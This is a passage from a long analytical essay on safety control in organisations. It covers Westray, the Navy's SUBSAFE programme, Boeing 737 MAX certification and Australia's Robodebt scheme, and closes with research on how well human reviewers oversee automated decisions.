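Raising the arrival rate by 50%, from 3.2 to 4.8 an hour, reduces the room for a burst by two-thirds. The crew still keeps up at this higher rate, so a supervisor who looks only at completed work will see it performing better than before. Unlike the swings in the inspection backlog, the collapse can occur without a delay in reporting.

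Rudolph and Repenning conclude that following established routines without questioning them may sometimes be the best way to stop interruptions from accumulating, because reflection takes time. This is risky if the routine is wrong, as the instructions at Moerdijk were. It would be safer to reduce the load before the crew reaches the tipping point, for example by postponing a start-up when several instruments are already faulty.

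### The Westray mine

On 9 May 1992, methane and coal dust exploded in the Westray coal mine in Nova Scotia, Canada, killing 26 miners. The mine had officially opened less than eight months earlier and was already producing less coal than its owner had promised. A public inquiry found that the company had let explosive coal dust build up and had tampered with methane detectors. On 29 April, inspectors had ordered the company to deal with the dust, but they did not make sure it complied.

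David Cooke's *A system dynamics analysis of the Westray mine disaster* (2003) turns the inquiry's account into a simulation that connects safety, production, the workforce and the mine's capacity. When production falls behind, managers pay less attention to safety and workers follow their example. Conditions become more dangerous, and the resulting incidents interrupt production and put the mine further behind.

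Unlike at NASA, the loop at Westray had only months to operate. Westray is also a poor example of gradual decline from a good standard, because the mine had serious safety problems from the beginning. The inspectors knew about the dust, so this part of the failure was a lack of enforcement rather than information.

### What the models were tested against

All these models show that ordinary pressures and delays alone could make an organisation dangerous, without anyone intending harm. Whether they did so in a particular organisation depends on how strong the links were, and the modellers measured few of them.

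| Model | Evidence used to build it | Important assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Capability trap | Interviews, records and performance data from companies | How fast capability grows and erodes in the hypothetical process |
| NASA's safety organisation | Accident reports, interviews, books, articles and the modellers' own experience | How strongly success causes complacency, and how credibility affects influence |
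| Interruptions | Published accounts of disasters and psychological research on stress | The exact shape of the curve relating stress to performance |
| Westray | The public inquiry's account | Numerical values for commitment to safety |

A modeller can count launches and staff, but has to invent a scale for complacency or credibility. Dulac and colleagues checked that each part of their model behaved sensibly on its own before connecting the parts. This check can reveal mistakes in the equations, but not whether NASA's managers become complacent at the simulated rate. The researchers listed validation as future work and wrote that their warning signs still needed to be evaluated on the real system.

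Making a model fit past events is also easier than it looks. In *A Hybrid Approach to the Creation of Dynamic Risk Management Models*, Dulac, Owens and colleagues write that modellers traditionally start from a known problem, propose loops that might explain it, and build a simulation to test the explanation. If the simulation does not reproduce the accident, they can change the loops or the settings until it does. None of the four models was tested by predicting outcomes in organisations that were not used to build it.

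Without such tests, it is easy to apply a model too widely. *The Capability Trap*, a 2017 conference paper, uses the fatal collapse of the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis as one example. But US accident investigators attributed that collapse mainly to steel plates that the original designers had made too thin. More maintenance would not have corrected this error, although a thorough design review might have found it.

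Researchers could test the NASA group's warning signs without establishing every number in the model by following many plants, as in the proposed test of drift. They would record open investigations and waivers every month, and predict in advance that open investigations would rise first. They could also repeat Du Pont's comparison, choosing at random which plants began the programme first.

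## Central command, delegation and independent checks

Every safety control structure specifies who may decide what. A company can write one set of rules for all its plants, or set goals and let each plant choose how to meet them. It can also use polycentric control, in which several controllers pursue their own goals with their own powers, or give a separate authority the power to stop unsafe work. Most organisations mix these arrangements, which differ in how they handle information, delay and conflicting goals.

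| Arrangement | Information | Delay | Conflicting goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central rules | The centre can pool reports from many sites but misses local detail | Quick to apply, slow to change | Local managers cannot trade safety for output, but the centre still can |
| Goals with local discretion | Decisions draw on local knowledge, but the centre has trouble judging them | Sites can adapt quickly | Local managers make the trade-off under local pressure |
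| Polycentric control | Each controller knows its own part, and perhaps nobody knows the whole | Quick within a part, slow when parts must agree | Controllers may work against each other |
| Separate safety authority | Bad news can bypass production managers, if someone sends it | Approval takes extra time | Safety has its own advocate, who may lose influence |

### Four ways to divide control

Central rules suit hazards that are the same everywhere and too rare at any one site for its manager to understand, such as slippery restaurant floors. They fail when the people who write them do not understand the work. Lintern and Kugler, in *Management by Hierarchical Control versus Mindfulness*, cite the 1996 merger of the US railways Union Pacific and Southern Pacific. Managers imposed new procedures without understanding how the work was done, which disrupted operations and appears to have led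 to several accidents. Flach and colleagues argue that no level has a privileged view of the whole system, and that information one level needs may be noise to another.

Regulators turned toward setting goals and letting companies decide how to meet them partly because of the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people. The public inquiry recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case, a documented argument that its installation is safe enough. According to Accou and Reniers (2020), in *Introducing the Extended Safety Fractal*, other high-risk industries adopted the same approach, which requires each company to identify its own critical activities. The company usually knows its equipment better than a regulator does. But critics complain that the resulting safety management systems are bureaucratic and remote from the work. Accou and Reniers quote one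 critic's claim that most regulators cannot tell whether a company's system is effective. They call this a bold statement, but it is consistent with the good marks inspectors gave Moerdijk.

According to Wahlström and Rollenhagen, polycentric control differs from hierarchical control only in that each controller may have its own objectives. Air traffic control has some of the advantages of polycentric control. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues explain in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that its designers divided the airspace into sectors that do not interact, and they limit and control how aircraft pass between them. A controller can therefore manage one sector without following events three sectors away. The departments behind the Zeebrugge accident were also semi-independent, but their decisions affected the same ship. Wahlström and Rollenhagen concede that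 nothing guarantees polycentric controllers will act for the good of the whole, and they want new design rules before anyone adopts polycentric control as a principle for hazardous systems. Those rules would at least have to settle who decides when two controllers disagree.

A separate safety authority takes some decisions away from people with production targets. After the loss of Columbia, the accident board told NASA to create one. In *Rep. Boehert Opening Statement at Hearing on NASA’s Organizational and Management Challenges*, the chairman of the US House committee that oversees NASA noted that the Challenger commission and a later review had made similar recommendations. NASA's difficulty seems to have been keeping such a body strong, and the simulated authority failed in the same way in a quarter of the runs.

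An organisation can also protect safety by combining the roles of director and chief safety officer instead of separating them. SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization* reports that the head of the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme told the same hearing that he held both roles in a very flat organisation and heard about safety problems as they happened. This shortens the delay before the director learns of a problem, but it depends heavily on one person's priorities. The post has an eight-year term, which gives its holder less reason than most managers to leave a problem for a successor.

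### How authority moves on an aircraft carrier

Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini's *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991) described a more flexible arrangement, based on field studies of US air traffic control, a Californian electricity company and two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. Researchers call these high-reliability organisations because they do dangerous work for long periods with few serious accidents.

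La Porte and Consolini found that routine work followed an ordinary hierarchy with ranks and standard procedures. When the tempo rose, such as when a carrier was landing aircraft about a minute apart, authority moved to whoever had the relevant skill and information, and officers deferred to people of lower rank. In an emergency, everyone took up duties assigned and rehearsed beforehand. When the pressure eased, the ordinary hierarchy returned.

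An earlier paper from the same project, *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), reports that even the most junior sailor on the flight deck could suspend flight operations without asking a superior. This mainly saves time. If a sailor saw a loose tool on the landing area and had to report it through three officers who each took 20 seconds to understand the report, the order to stop would come a minute later, when the next aircraft could already be landing.

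The studies do not show that this flexibility caused the good safety records. The researchers chose organisations that already had such records, so they could not tell whether other organisations with the same habits had more accidents. Leveson and colleagues suggest instead that the records are due to slack that designers built into these systems. Controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake, and a carrier in peacetime has many ways to delay or divert a landing. The researchers studied carriers only in peacetime. In a war, with no other airfield in reach, stopping deck operations could mean losing an aircraft, and officers might be less willing to let a junior sailor decide.

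### SUBSAFE

The same navy controls submarine safety through strict central certification. On 10 April 1963 the submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive with 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress what the Navy believed had happened. Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. At the last shipyard visit, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship. They found 14% substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in all. This was enough to justify testing every joint, but the schedule took priority. At least one joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. Spray then caused short circuits that shut down the reactor, and ice probably blocked the pipes needed to blow the ballast tanks empty.

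The Navy created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, less than two months later. Its only purpose is to make sure a submarine keeps water out and can return to the surface. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor.

Certification depends on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, such as weld forms, test results and signatures. If the record of a job is missing, the Navy will not certify the work, however good it is or whoever did it. Anyone who later opens a certified system must document and sign for the work again. Inspectors also check critical equipment at fixed intervals, because it can corrode after it has been certified.

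At headquarters, the Navy splits authority among three independent groups. Programme managers manage cost and schedule. Technical authorities set the requirements, and only they can approve an exception, so a programme manager who is running late cannot waive a test. A safety office audits everyone who does the work, including headquarters. Before sea trials, the certifying official must confirm that all three groups agree and must discuss any dissent. Designers and senior managers, including the contractors', routinely sail on those trials, so their own safety depends on the quality of the work.

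These rules are central but not fixed. The Navy changed the original criteria 37 times in the first 11 years.

### What SUBSAFE's record can show

The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, an average of one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost one, Scorpion, in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. At the old rate, the Navy would have expected about 13 losses, and the chance of losing no more than one would have been roughly 1 in 40,000.

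Comparison with the old rate favours SUBSAFE, though, because that rate includes the primitive submarines of the early twentieth century. In the 18 years between the Second World War and SUBSAFE, the Navy lost three submarines, Cochino, Stickleback and Thresher. At that rate, it would have lost between six and seven in 40 years on average, and the chance of losing no more than one would have been about 1 in 100. So submarines very probably did become safer, but these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from SUBSAFE and how much from better designs, materials and training. By the 3/n rule, 40 years without losing a certified submarine is consistent with a true rate as high as one loss every 13 years.

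In January 2005 the submarine San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died, but the damaged submarine surfaced and reached port. This is a single case, but the collision directly tested the hull and the ballast system, which an uneventful year does not do.

The accident record also did not show when the programme was deteriorating. In the mid-1980s, according to Sullivan, audits and a senior review group found that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat requirements as goals. The Navy had already set up the independent safety office in 1985, and the Challenger accident the following January made the review more urgent. SUBSAFE had drifted like other organisations, but its auditors noticed the problem before an accident revealed it.

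### Why both arrangements can work

Central certification works for SUBSAFE because the hazard changes slowly, engineers can state the requirement in advance, and a record made today is still useful next year. A weld, for example, will be in much the same condition when the inspector arrives to sign for it. On a carrier's flight deck, most information is useless within a minute, and an aircraft about to land can't wait for a signature. A carrier needs both central certification and decisions delegated to the deck, because somebody must have inspected the arresting cable before a sailor there decides whether the next aircraft may use it.

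On carriers and in SUBSAFE, stopping work is much easier than relaxing a limit. A junior sailor on a carrier can halt flights, but this authority does not extend to skipping an inspection. In SUBSAFE, a missing form can hold up a submarine, while an exception needs a technical authority's approval. The Navy can also afford to stop, since a delayed submarine costs it money but no competitor will take over the patrols. A company that is losing orders to a rival may find the same rules much harder to keep.

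### How the Boeing 737 MAX won approval

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both cases a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and flight-control software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time.

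The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner. US law allows it to authorise a manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, but by November 2016 had delegated 79 of 91. The delegated work came to include the safety assessment of MCAS. According to the House transportation committee's 2020 report, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 people in Boeing's delegated organisation.

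Boeing first designed MCAS for rare, sharp manoeuvres at high speed. The software could move the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The inspector general found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents to the FAA detailing the change. FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the people who decided on pilot training said they did not. The people who needed the information were therefore working from an outdated process model.

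The House investigators also found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test, and pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements.

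Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the older 737 to the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required it. In 2013, Boeing staff worried that describing MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training, so they decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. According to the House investigators, they consulted a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA, who agreed. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorised employees who answered said they had perceived possible undue pressure.

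These employees were in a similar position to the supervisor whose production bonus crowded out maintenance, except that they effectively had two employers, only one of which paid their salary. SUBSAFE also depends on records that contractors produce, so delegation alone does not explain the difference. But the Navy assigns its own supervising authority to each contractor, and an official who does not work for the shipbuilder makes the final decision.

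The FAA was also slow to act on what it knew, so better information alone would not have been enough. After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that about 15 more fatal accidents could occur over the life of the fleet if the aircraft was not corrected. The FAA reminded pilots of an emergency procedure. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software, and the second crash came 132 days after the first.

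### Reforms since the crashes

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020. Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors, to activate only once for each high reading, and never to overpower a pilot pulling back on the controls. The following month Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, gives the FAA a say in who acts on its behalf, and forbids companies from interfering with them. The FAA must also check assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates the assessments that depend on them.

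The law has not removed the pressure on authorised staff. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the Act reported that Boeing's reorganisation had given these staff more independence, but that managers still had opportunities to retaliate against them. A month earlier, a door plug had blown off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts. In 2025 the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the accident on Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers, and said that ineffective FAA oversight had contributed.

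In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million against Boeing for violations in 2023 and 2024. It alleged that one employee had pressed an authorised colleague to approve a 737 MAX in time for its delivery date, although the colleague had found that it did not meet the standards. The authorised employee had apparently reached the right judgement, which suggests the check can work. The same month, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some final airworthiness certificates, with Boeing staff and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. If both groups record the faults they find, the FAA can compare the records to learn whether Boeing's staff let more through.

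### Perrow's dilemma

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems, such as nuclear power stations, need central and local control at once. They are complex, meaning that their parts affect each other in ways nobody planned, so operators on the spot must be free to investigate. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that trouble spreads quickly and there is no slack, so everyone must carry out a prescribed response immediately. Perrow concluded that no organisation can satisfy both demands, and that serious accidents in such systems are therefore inevitable.

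La Porte and Consolini partly answer Perrow, because they found that aircraft carrier crews moved between central and local control as the work changed. But to do this, people have to recognise which situation they are in. A carrier's crew can see that the deck is busy, whereas operators at Three Mile Island, the accident that prompted Perrow's theory, misunderstood the state of the reactor for more than two hours. A rule for switching control would not have helped them find out what was wrong.

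Leveson and colleagues reply that complexity and coupling depend on design, so systems in the same industry can differ in both. They point out that mining, which Perrow rated as loosely coupled, has historically been very dangerous, while commercial aircraft, which he rated as complex and tightly coupled, seldom crash. Perrow admitted that he may have inferred his ratings partly from how often accidents happened. He was explaining accidents caused by unexpected interactions, not all accidents, so mining is weaker evidence against him than it looks. Still, if engineers can loosen a system's coupling, accidents in it are not inevitable. Leveson and colleagues acknowledge that loosely coupled designs are often less efficient, so organisations under pressure to cut costs may remove the slack that engineers built in.

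### When a second check adds risk

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, argues in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that extra safeguards can create new dangers. During the Cold War, the US Air Force kept a nuclear-armed bomber near its radar base at Thule, Greenland, partly so that the crew could confirm whether an attack had destroyed the base. In 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles away. Its nuclear weapons did not detonate, but if one had destroyed the base, commanders might have mistaken the accident for the kind of attack the bomber was there to confirm.

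Extra checks can also make people less careful. Suppose an inspector catches 90% of defects, missing 100 out of 1,000. Two equally skilled, independent inspectors would miss only 10. But if each relaxes because of the other and catches only 70%, together they miss 90, almost as many as one careful inspector. The managers who launched Challenger made a similar mistake. They trusted a second O-ring to hold if the first failed, but cold weather weakened both.

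Leveson and colleagues accept much of this but deny that it makes accidents inevitable, because engineers can often remove a hazard without adding anything. Some duplication is worth having. Comparing the two sensors on the 737 MAX, for example, would have revealed that they disagreed. SUBSAFE partly avoids the problem of relaxed inspectors by giving its groups different jobs, so none can assume another has done its work.

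### Rules, attention and adaptation

Lintern and Kugler contrast Leveson's hierarchical control with mindfulness, the constant attention to small signs of trouble that Weick and other researchers found in high-reliability organisations. They object that no analysis can anticipate every hazard, and that a rule that removes one hazard can create another. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted locks to keep attackers out of the cockpit. In 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 used such a lock to keep the captain out and deliberately crashed the aircraft.

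The example is a good one, but Lintern and Kugler go too far when they claim that such a crash would have been impossible before 2001. EgyptAir flight 990 crashed in 1999 even though the captain had managed to return to the cockpit, and US investigators attributed the loss to the relief first officer's control inputs. Lintern and Kugler also treat control as the enforcement of procedures, whereas Leveson includes equipment design and shared values. Mindfulness is also little help to a safety manager who must decide which of several hundred valves to test. Lintern and Kugler themselves recommend combining control and mindfulness, with fewer rules where work is unpredictable.

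In *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014), Erik Hollnagel argues that safety researchers pay too much attention to failure. Work usually goes well because people adjust to conditions that their instructions do not cover, and the same adjustments occasionally lead to accidents. He therefore advises studying ordinary successful work. In Rasmussen's account, though, such adjustments also move work toward the safety limit. An operator who skips a redundant step and one who skips a vital step may both finish the day without an accident. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to know where the limit is and check how close the work is to it, which is again a control loop. Hollnagel is right that the loop should also collect information on days when nothing goes wrong.

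### Power and blame

A diagram in which instructions flow down and reports flow up can make an organisation look more cooperative than it is. In *Taming Prometheus* (2009), the sociologist Susan Silbey criticises research on safety culture for paying too little attention to power and conflicting interests. The same criticism applies to control diagrams. In the usual diagram, Congress controls the FAA and the FAA controls Boeing. Yet *The New York Times* reported in 2019 that Boeing had lobbied for a law that increased delegation and made it harder for the FAA to take work back. The law took effect about three weeks before the Lion Air crash. A diagram showing only official lines of control would omit Boeing's lobbying, which was one of the strongest influences on the FAA.

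Analysts can add these influences to the diagram, as Rasmussen did when he traced how shipowners swayed the societies that certified their ships. They should also record who pays each controller and who can dismiss them. But showing a powerful company's influence in a diagram will not make the company give any of it up, and analysts who work for that company may prefer to leave its influence out.

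The objection about blame is that if the whole structure caused an accident, nobody in particular has to answer for it. Leveson avoids blame because it discourages people from reporting and tends to end an investigation too early. Those are good reasons to keep it out of an accident analysis, but courts and boards still have to decide who knew of a danger and could have prevented it. US prosecutors charged only one person over the 737 MAX, one of the two technical pilots, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. His trial did little to explain why the regulator misunderstood MCAS. SUBSAFE assigns responsibility more usefully, because its rules require those who authorise, perform and certify a job to sign for their own part before the submarine dives.

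## What changes when software makes the decisions

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, decisions about people or processes. It may refuse a loan, rank job applicants or, as in the 737 MAX, move an aircraft's tail. After an organisation installs such a system, managers and regulators still depend on reports from lower levels, but the control loops behave differently.

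When software applies a rule wrongly, it repeats the mistake in every case the rule covers. Suppose 100 benefit officers each decide 200 cases a month, and one of them misreads a rule. The mistake can affect at most 200 cases a month, and a colleague who later opens one of those files may notice it. If a program decides all 20,000 cases and contains the same mistake, it can affect every one of them. But one correction to the program fixes every later decision, whereas retraining 100 officers takes months. Automation therefore makes it more important to correct mistakes quickly.

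Appeals and audits still take months, however fast the software runs. If it makes 1,000 wrong decisions a week and correcting it takes half a year, 26,000 people receive a wrong decision in the meantime.

Front-line staff also supply feedback that may not appear on any diagram. An officer who phones a claimant may learn, for example, that the claimant's employer closed in March. A program receives only the data its designers chose to collect, so when it replaces the officer, the organisation loses this information, even though every official reporting line is still in place.

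Whoever oversees the program needs a process model of both the software and the world it acts on. Leveson writes that most losses involving software come from wrong or missing requirements, as in the English reactor that overheated. Testing the code against its specification cannot find such errors, so someone has to compare the specification with the people or equipment it describes.

### The Robodebt rule

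Australia's Robodebt scheme tried to recover welfare overpayments by comparing what people had told the benefits agency with what their employers had told the tax office. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, investigated how the scheme began and why it lasted so long.

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, had compared these records for years. According to the commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), officers used to select the 20,000 or so files each year that showed the strongest signs of overpayment. They checked each file, contacted the person and, if the discrepancy remained, asked employers for detailed pay records. Robodebt was to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken officers about 43 years to check at the old pace.

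Under Robodebt, the department sent each person a letter asking them to explain the discrepancy online. If they didn't reply, couldn't explain it or agreed with the employer's figure, the system divided that figure evenly across the fortnights in the period the employer had listed, which was often the whole year. But the law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight.

In a simplified example of income averaging, a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. For the other 13 fortnights she has no work and correctly receives A$500 a fortnight. Suppose each dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight reduces the benefit by 50 cents. The system spreads her A$26,000 evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce each payment by A$450. It therefore calculates an overpayment of 13 × A$450 = A$5,850, and a 10% penalty raises the demand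 to A$6,435, although she owes nothing.

Officers had sometimes used averaging before, often with the person's agreement. It gives the right answer for someone with a steady income, but steady income was a poor assumption for people on benefits. The commission's expert on the method noted in Austaxpolicy that it was especially unlikely to suit students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

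### Removing the human checks

The government expected a package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt. The savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The department deliberately left its compliance division's phone number off the letters and told officers to direct people to the website. People had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's own site had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

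The department had evidence that this would go wrong. *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (Attorney-General's Department, 2023) describes a 2014 analysis in which just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manual calculation. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of people did not respond to the department's attempts to contact them, and all of them were likely to receive an averaged debt.

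In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the number of cases its officers had once reviewed in a year. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

Managers also measured the wrong thing. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* describes how they judged success by the number of completed reviews and the savings. An unanswered letter produced a debt, and a debt counted as a saving, so the measure improved even when the person had moved house and knew nothing about the letter. When critics pointed out that 20% of the early letters had led to no debt, the department denied that this was an error rate. The larger problem was the number of false debts among the other 80%.

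The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts. The Australian Prime Minister's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, gives a wider count of more than 500,000 victims. Some of the harm was irreversible. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had been caught up in the scheme and had died by suicide.

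### Where the warnings stopped

A second department, Social Services, was responsible for welfare law. Its lawyers warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with that law. The government stopped relying on averaging alone about five years later.

| Date | Warning | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' lawyers question averaging | Two ministers learned in February 2015 that the law would need to change, but the proposal to Cabinet in March omitted this |
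| 2015 | The pilot shows that most people do not respond | Staff drafted a briefing for the head of Human Services, but a manager stopped it |
| 2016–17 | A compliance officer reports that the process lacks the information to calculate debts properly | Her superiors, then the head of the department, who did not engage with her concerns |
| December 2016 | The main association of welfare charities objects to averaging | The minister improved the website and letters but kept averaging |
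| March 2017 | A tribunal rules averaging unlawful | Human Services' appeals staff and chief lawyer |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft opinion says averaging is not permissible | Social Services paid for the opinion but never had it completed |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers advise that a woman challenging her debt in court has good prospects | Human Services sought a further opinion, which took six months |

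The final opinion, from the Solicitor-General, arrived on 24 September 2019. The responsible minister did not learn of it until 29 October, and on 19 November he announced that the department would no longer raise debts from averaged income alone.

The tribunal was the check most likely to find the error, because it looked at individual cases in detail. Human Services carried out the tribunal's orders in those cases but went on averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal the decisions, nor did it refer them to Social Services, although the two departments had agreed to refer significant rulings. The Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* explains that the tribunal's first-level hearings were private and its decisions unpublished, so other people could not see and follow the example of someone who had won. The Commonwealth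 Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes a court's later conclusion that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding these rulings or appealing against them.

The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, had a better chance of changing the rule itself. He began an investigation in early 2017 and asked for Social Services' legal advice. The department first sent only a new opinion that supported averaging. When he asked again, it sent the 2014 advice but falsely said that Human Services had since changed the process to meet the lawyers' concerns. In April he reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited his report against their critics for the next two years.

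The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official intentionally misled Social Services in 2015 and another intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four people it investigated of corrupt conduct and found too little admissible evidence to prosecute anyone.

### How much of this was automation

Robodebt was a simple program. The commission described it as a set of business rules that could not depart from defined actions, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. An overseer could have understood the averaging rule in five minutes, but would have needed more knowledge to understand how people on benefits earn money and whether they open old letters.

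The unlawful rule also produced wrong debts when officers applied it by hand, though more slowly. Human Services began using it in a manual programme in July 2015, a year before the online system started. In 2017 it added a manual step before any debt could be averaged, but over the next three financial years between 52% and 66% of debts still relied on averaging.

Automation mainly increased the scale of Robodebt and removed investigation. It made 866,857 reviews look affordable, and the predicted savings then gave officials a reason to ignore evidence against the rule. The five-year delay had a different cause, since many people saw the problem and reported it. Robodebt is therefore only weak evidence that software makes errors hard for those in charge to see, but much stronger evidence that a correct report can fail when the people who receive it do not want to act.

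### Testing the human reviewer

Governments often respond to such risks by requiring a person to check the software's decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for human oversight. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask, and that having a reviewer can make a bad system seem acceptable. He wanted agencies to show that a proposed form of review works before relying on it.

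A reviewer is a controller, so the four conditions for control apply. The reviewer must see the relevant facts, understand the system, be able to change the outcome and be free to disagree.

A whistle-blower at Human Services said that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already provided. A reviewer who cannot use that evidence can confirm only that the program did its arithmetic correctly.

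Reviewers can catch software's errors much better when they have their own information. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software estimates the risk to a child when somebody reports possible abuse, and a worker decides whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to display some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The workers had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they could notice that a score did not fit without detecting the fault itself.

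People who know that software makes mistakes can still fail to recognise one. In a 2025 randomised trial, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all received AI training, six cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the doctors given sound advice. The trial was small and used written cases, so the doctors couldn't examine a patient.

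Bias is harder to recognise than a wrong diagnosis, because it may not be visible in any single decision. Suppose a program rejects 20% of one group of job applicants and 30% of another that is equally qualified. A reviewer who sees ten applicants from each group would see, on average, two rejections in one and three in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. As with the slippery restaurant floors, someone has to pool the data to detect the problem.

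Experiments on hiring and lending suggest that reviewers miss bias. Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy to make such decisions with advice from software. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory program as one designed to be fair. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations. Without advice, participants selected white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the advice was severely biased, they followed it in up to 90% of cases.

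A reviewer needs time as well as the authority to change the outcome. At 20,000 cases a week, spending ten minutes on each would take about 95 reviewers working 35 hours a week. If a proper investigation takes two hours, the agency needs about 1,140. Employing that many would remove much of the saving that justified the software, so an agency under pressure to save money has a strong incentive to make reviews quick. Human Services had to hire large numbers of temporary staff anyway, to deal with people who could not use the website.

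Authority over individual cases is also not enough if the rule is wrong. The tribunal could cancel any debt that came before it, but it could not stop the next 20,000 letters.

The royal commission inferred that Human Services' chief lawyer did not recommend independent legal advice because she knew that executives did not want it. The anti-corruption commission later cleared her and three others. Whatever her reasons, people who expect to be punished for disagreeing may approve decisions they doubt. Experiments provide little evidence about this because participants' careers are not at stake, so laboratory results may overstate how often reviewers at work would object.

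### When review improves decisions

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), is the most comprehensive comparison so far of people and AI working together and alone. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. The combination did better than people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

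Suppose a reviewer catches half of a program's errors but also overturns 2% of its correct decisions. The table shows the results for 10,000 decisions.

| Program's error rate | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Correct decisions overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 160 | 1,160 |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 198 | 248 |

The same reviewer nearly halves the errors of a poor program but more than doubles those of a good one. Review reduces errors only when the program's error rate is above about 4%. An agency therefore can't judge the value of review without knowing how often its program is wrong, and it can find that out only by thoroughly investigating a sample of decisions.

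Counting errors this way gives them all equal weight, which is seldom right. The government loses some money when a reviewer wrongly cancels a valid debt, but a poor family may have to pay a false debt that a reviewer lets stand. Review can be worth having even when it increases the total number of errors, provided it prevents the worse kind.

**Courts and child protection.** In a randomised experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges saw an algorithm's recommendations about defendants awaiting trial in some cases but not in others. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judges' decisions on cash bail. Replacing the judges with the algorithm would have made the decisions less accurate.

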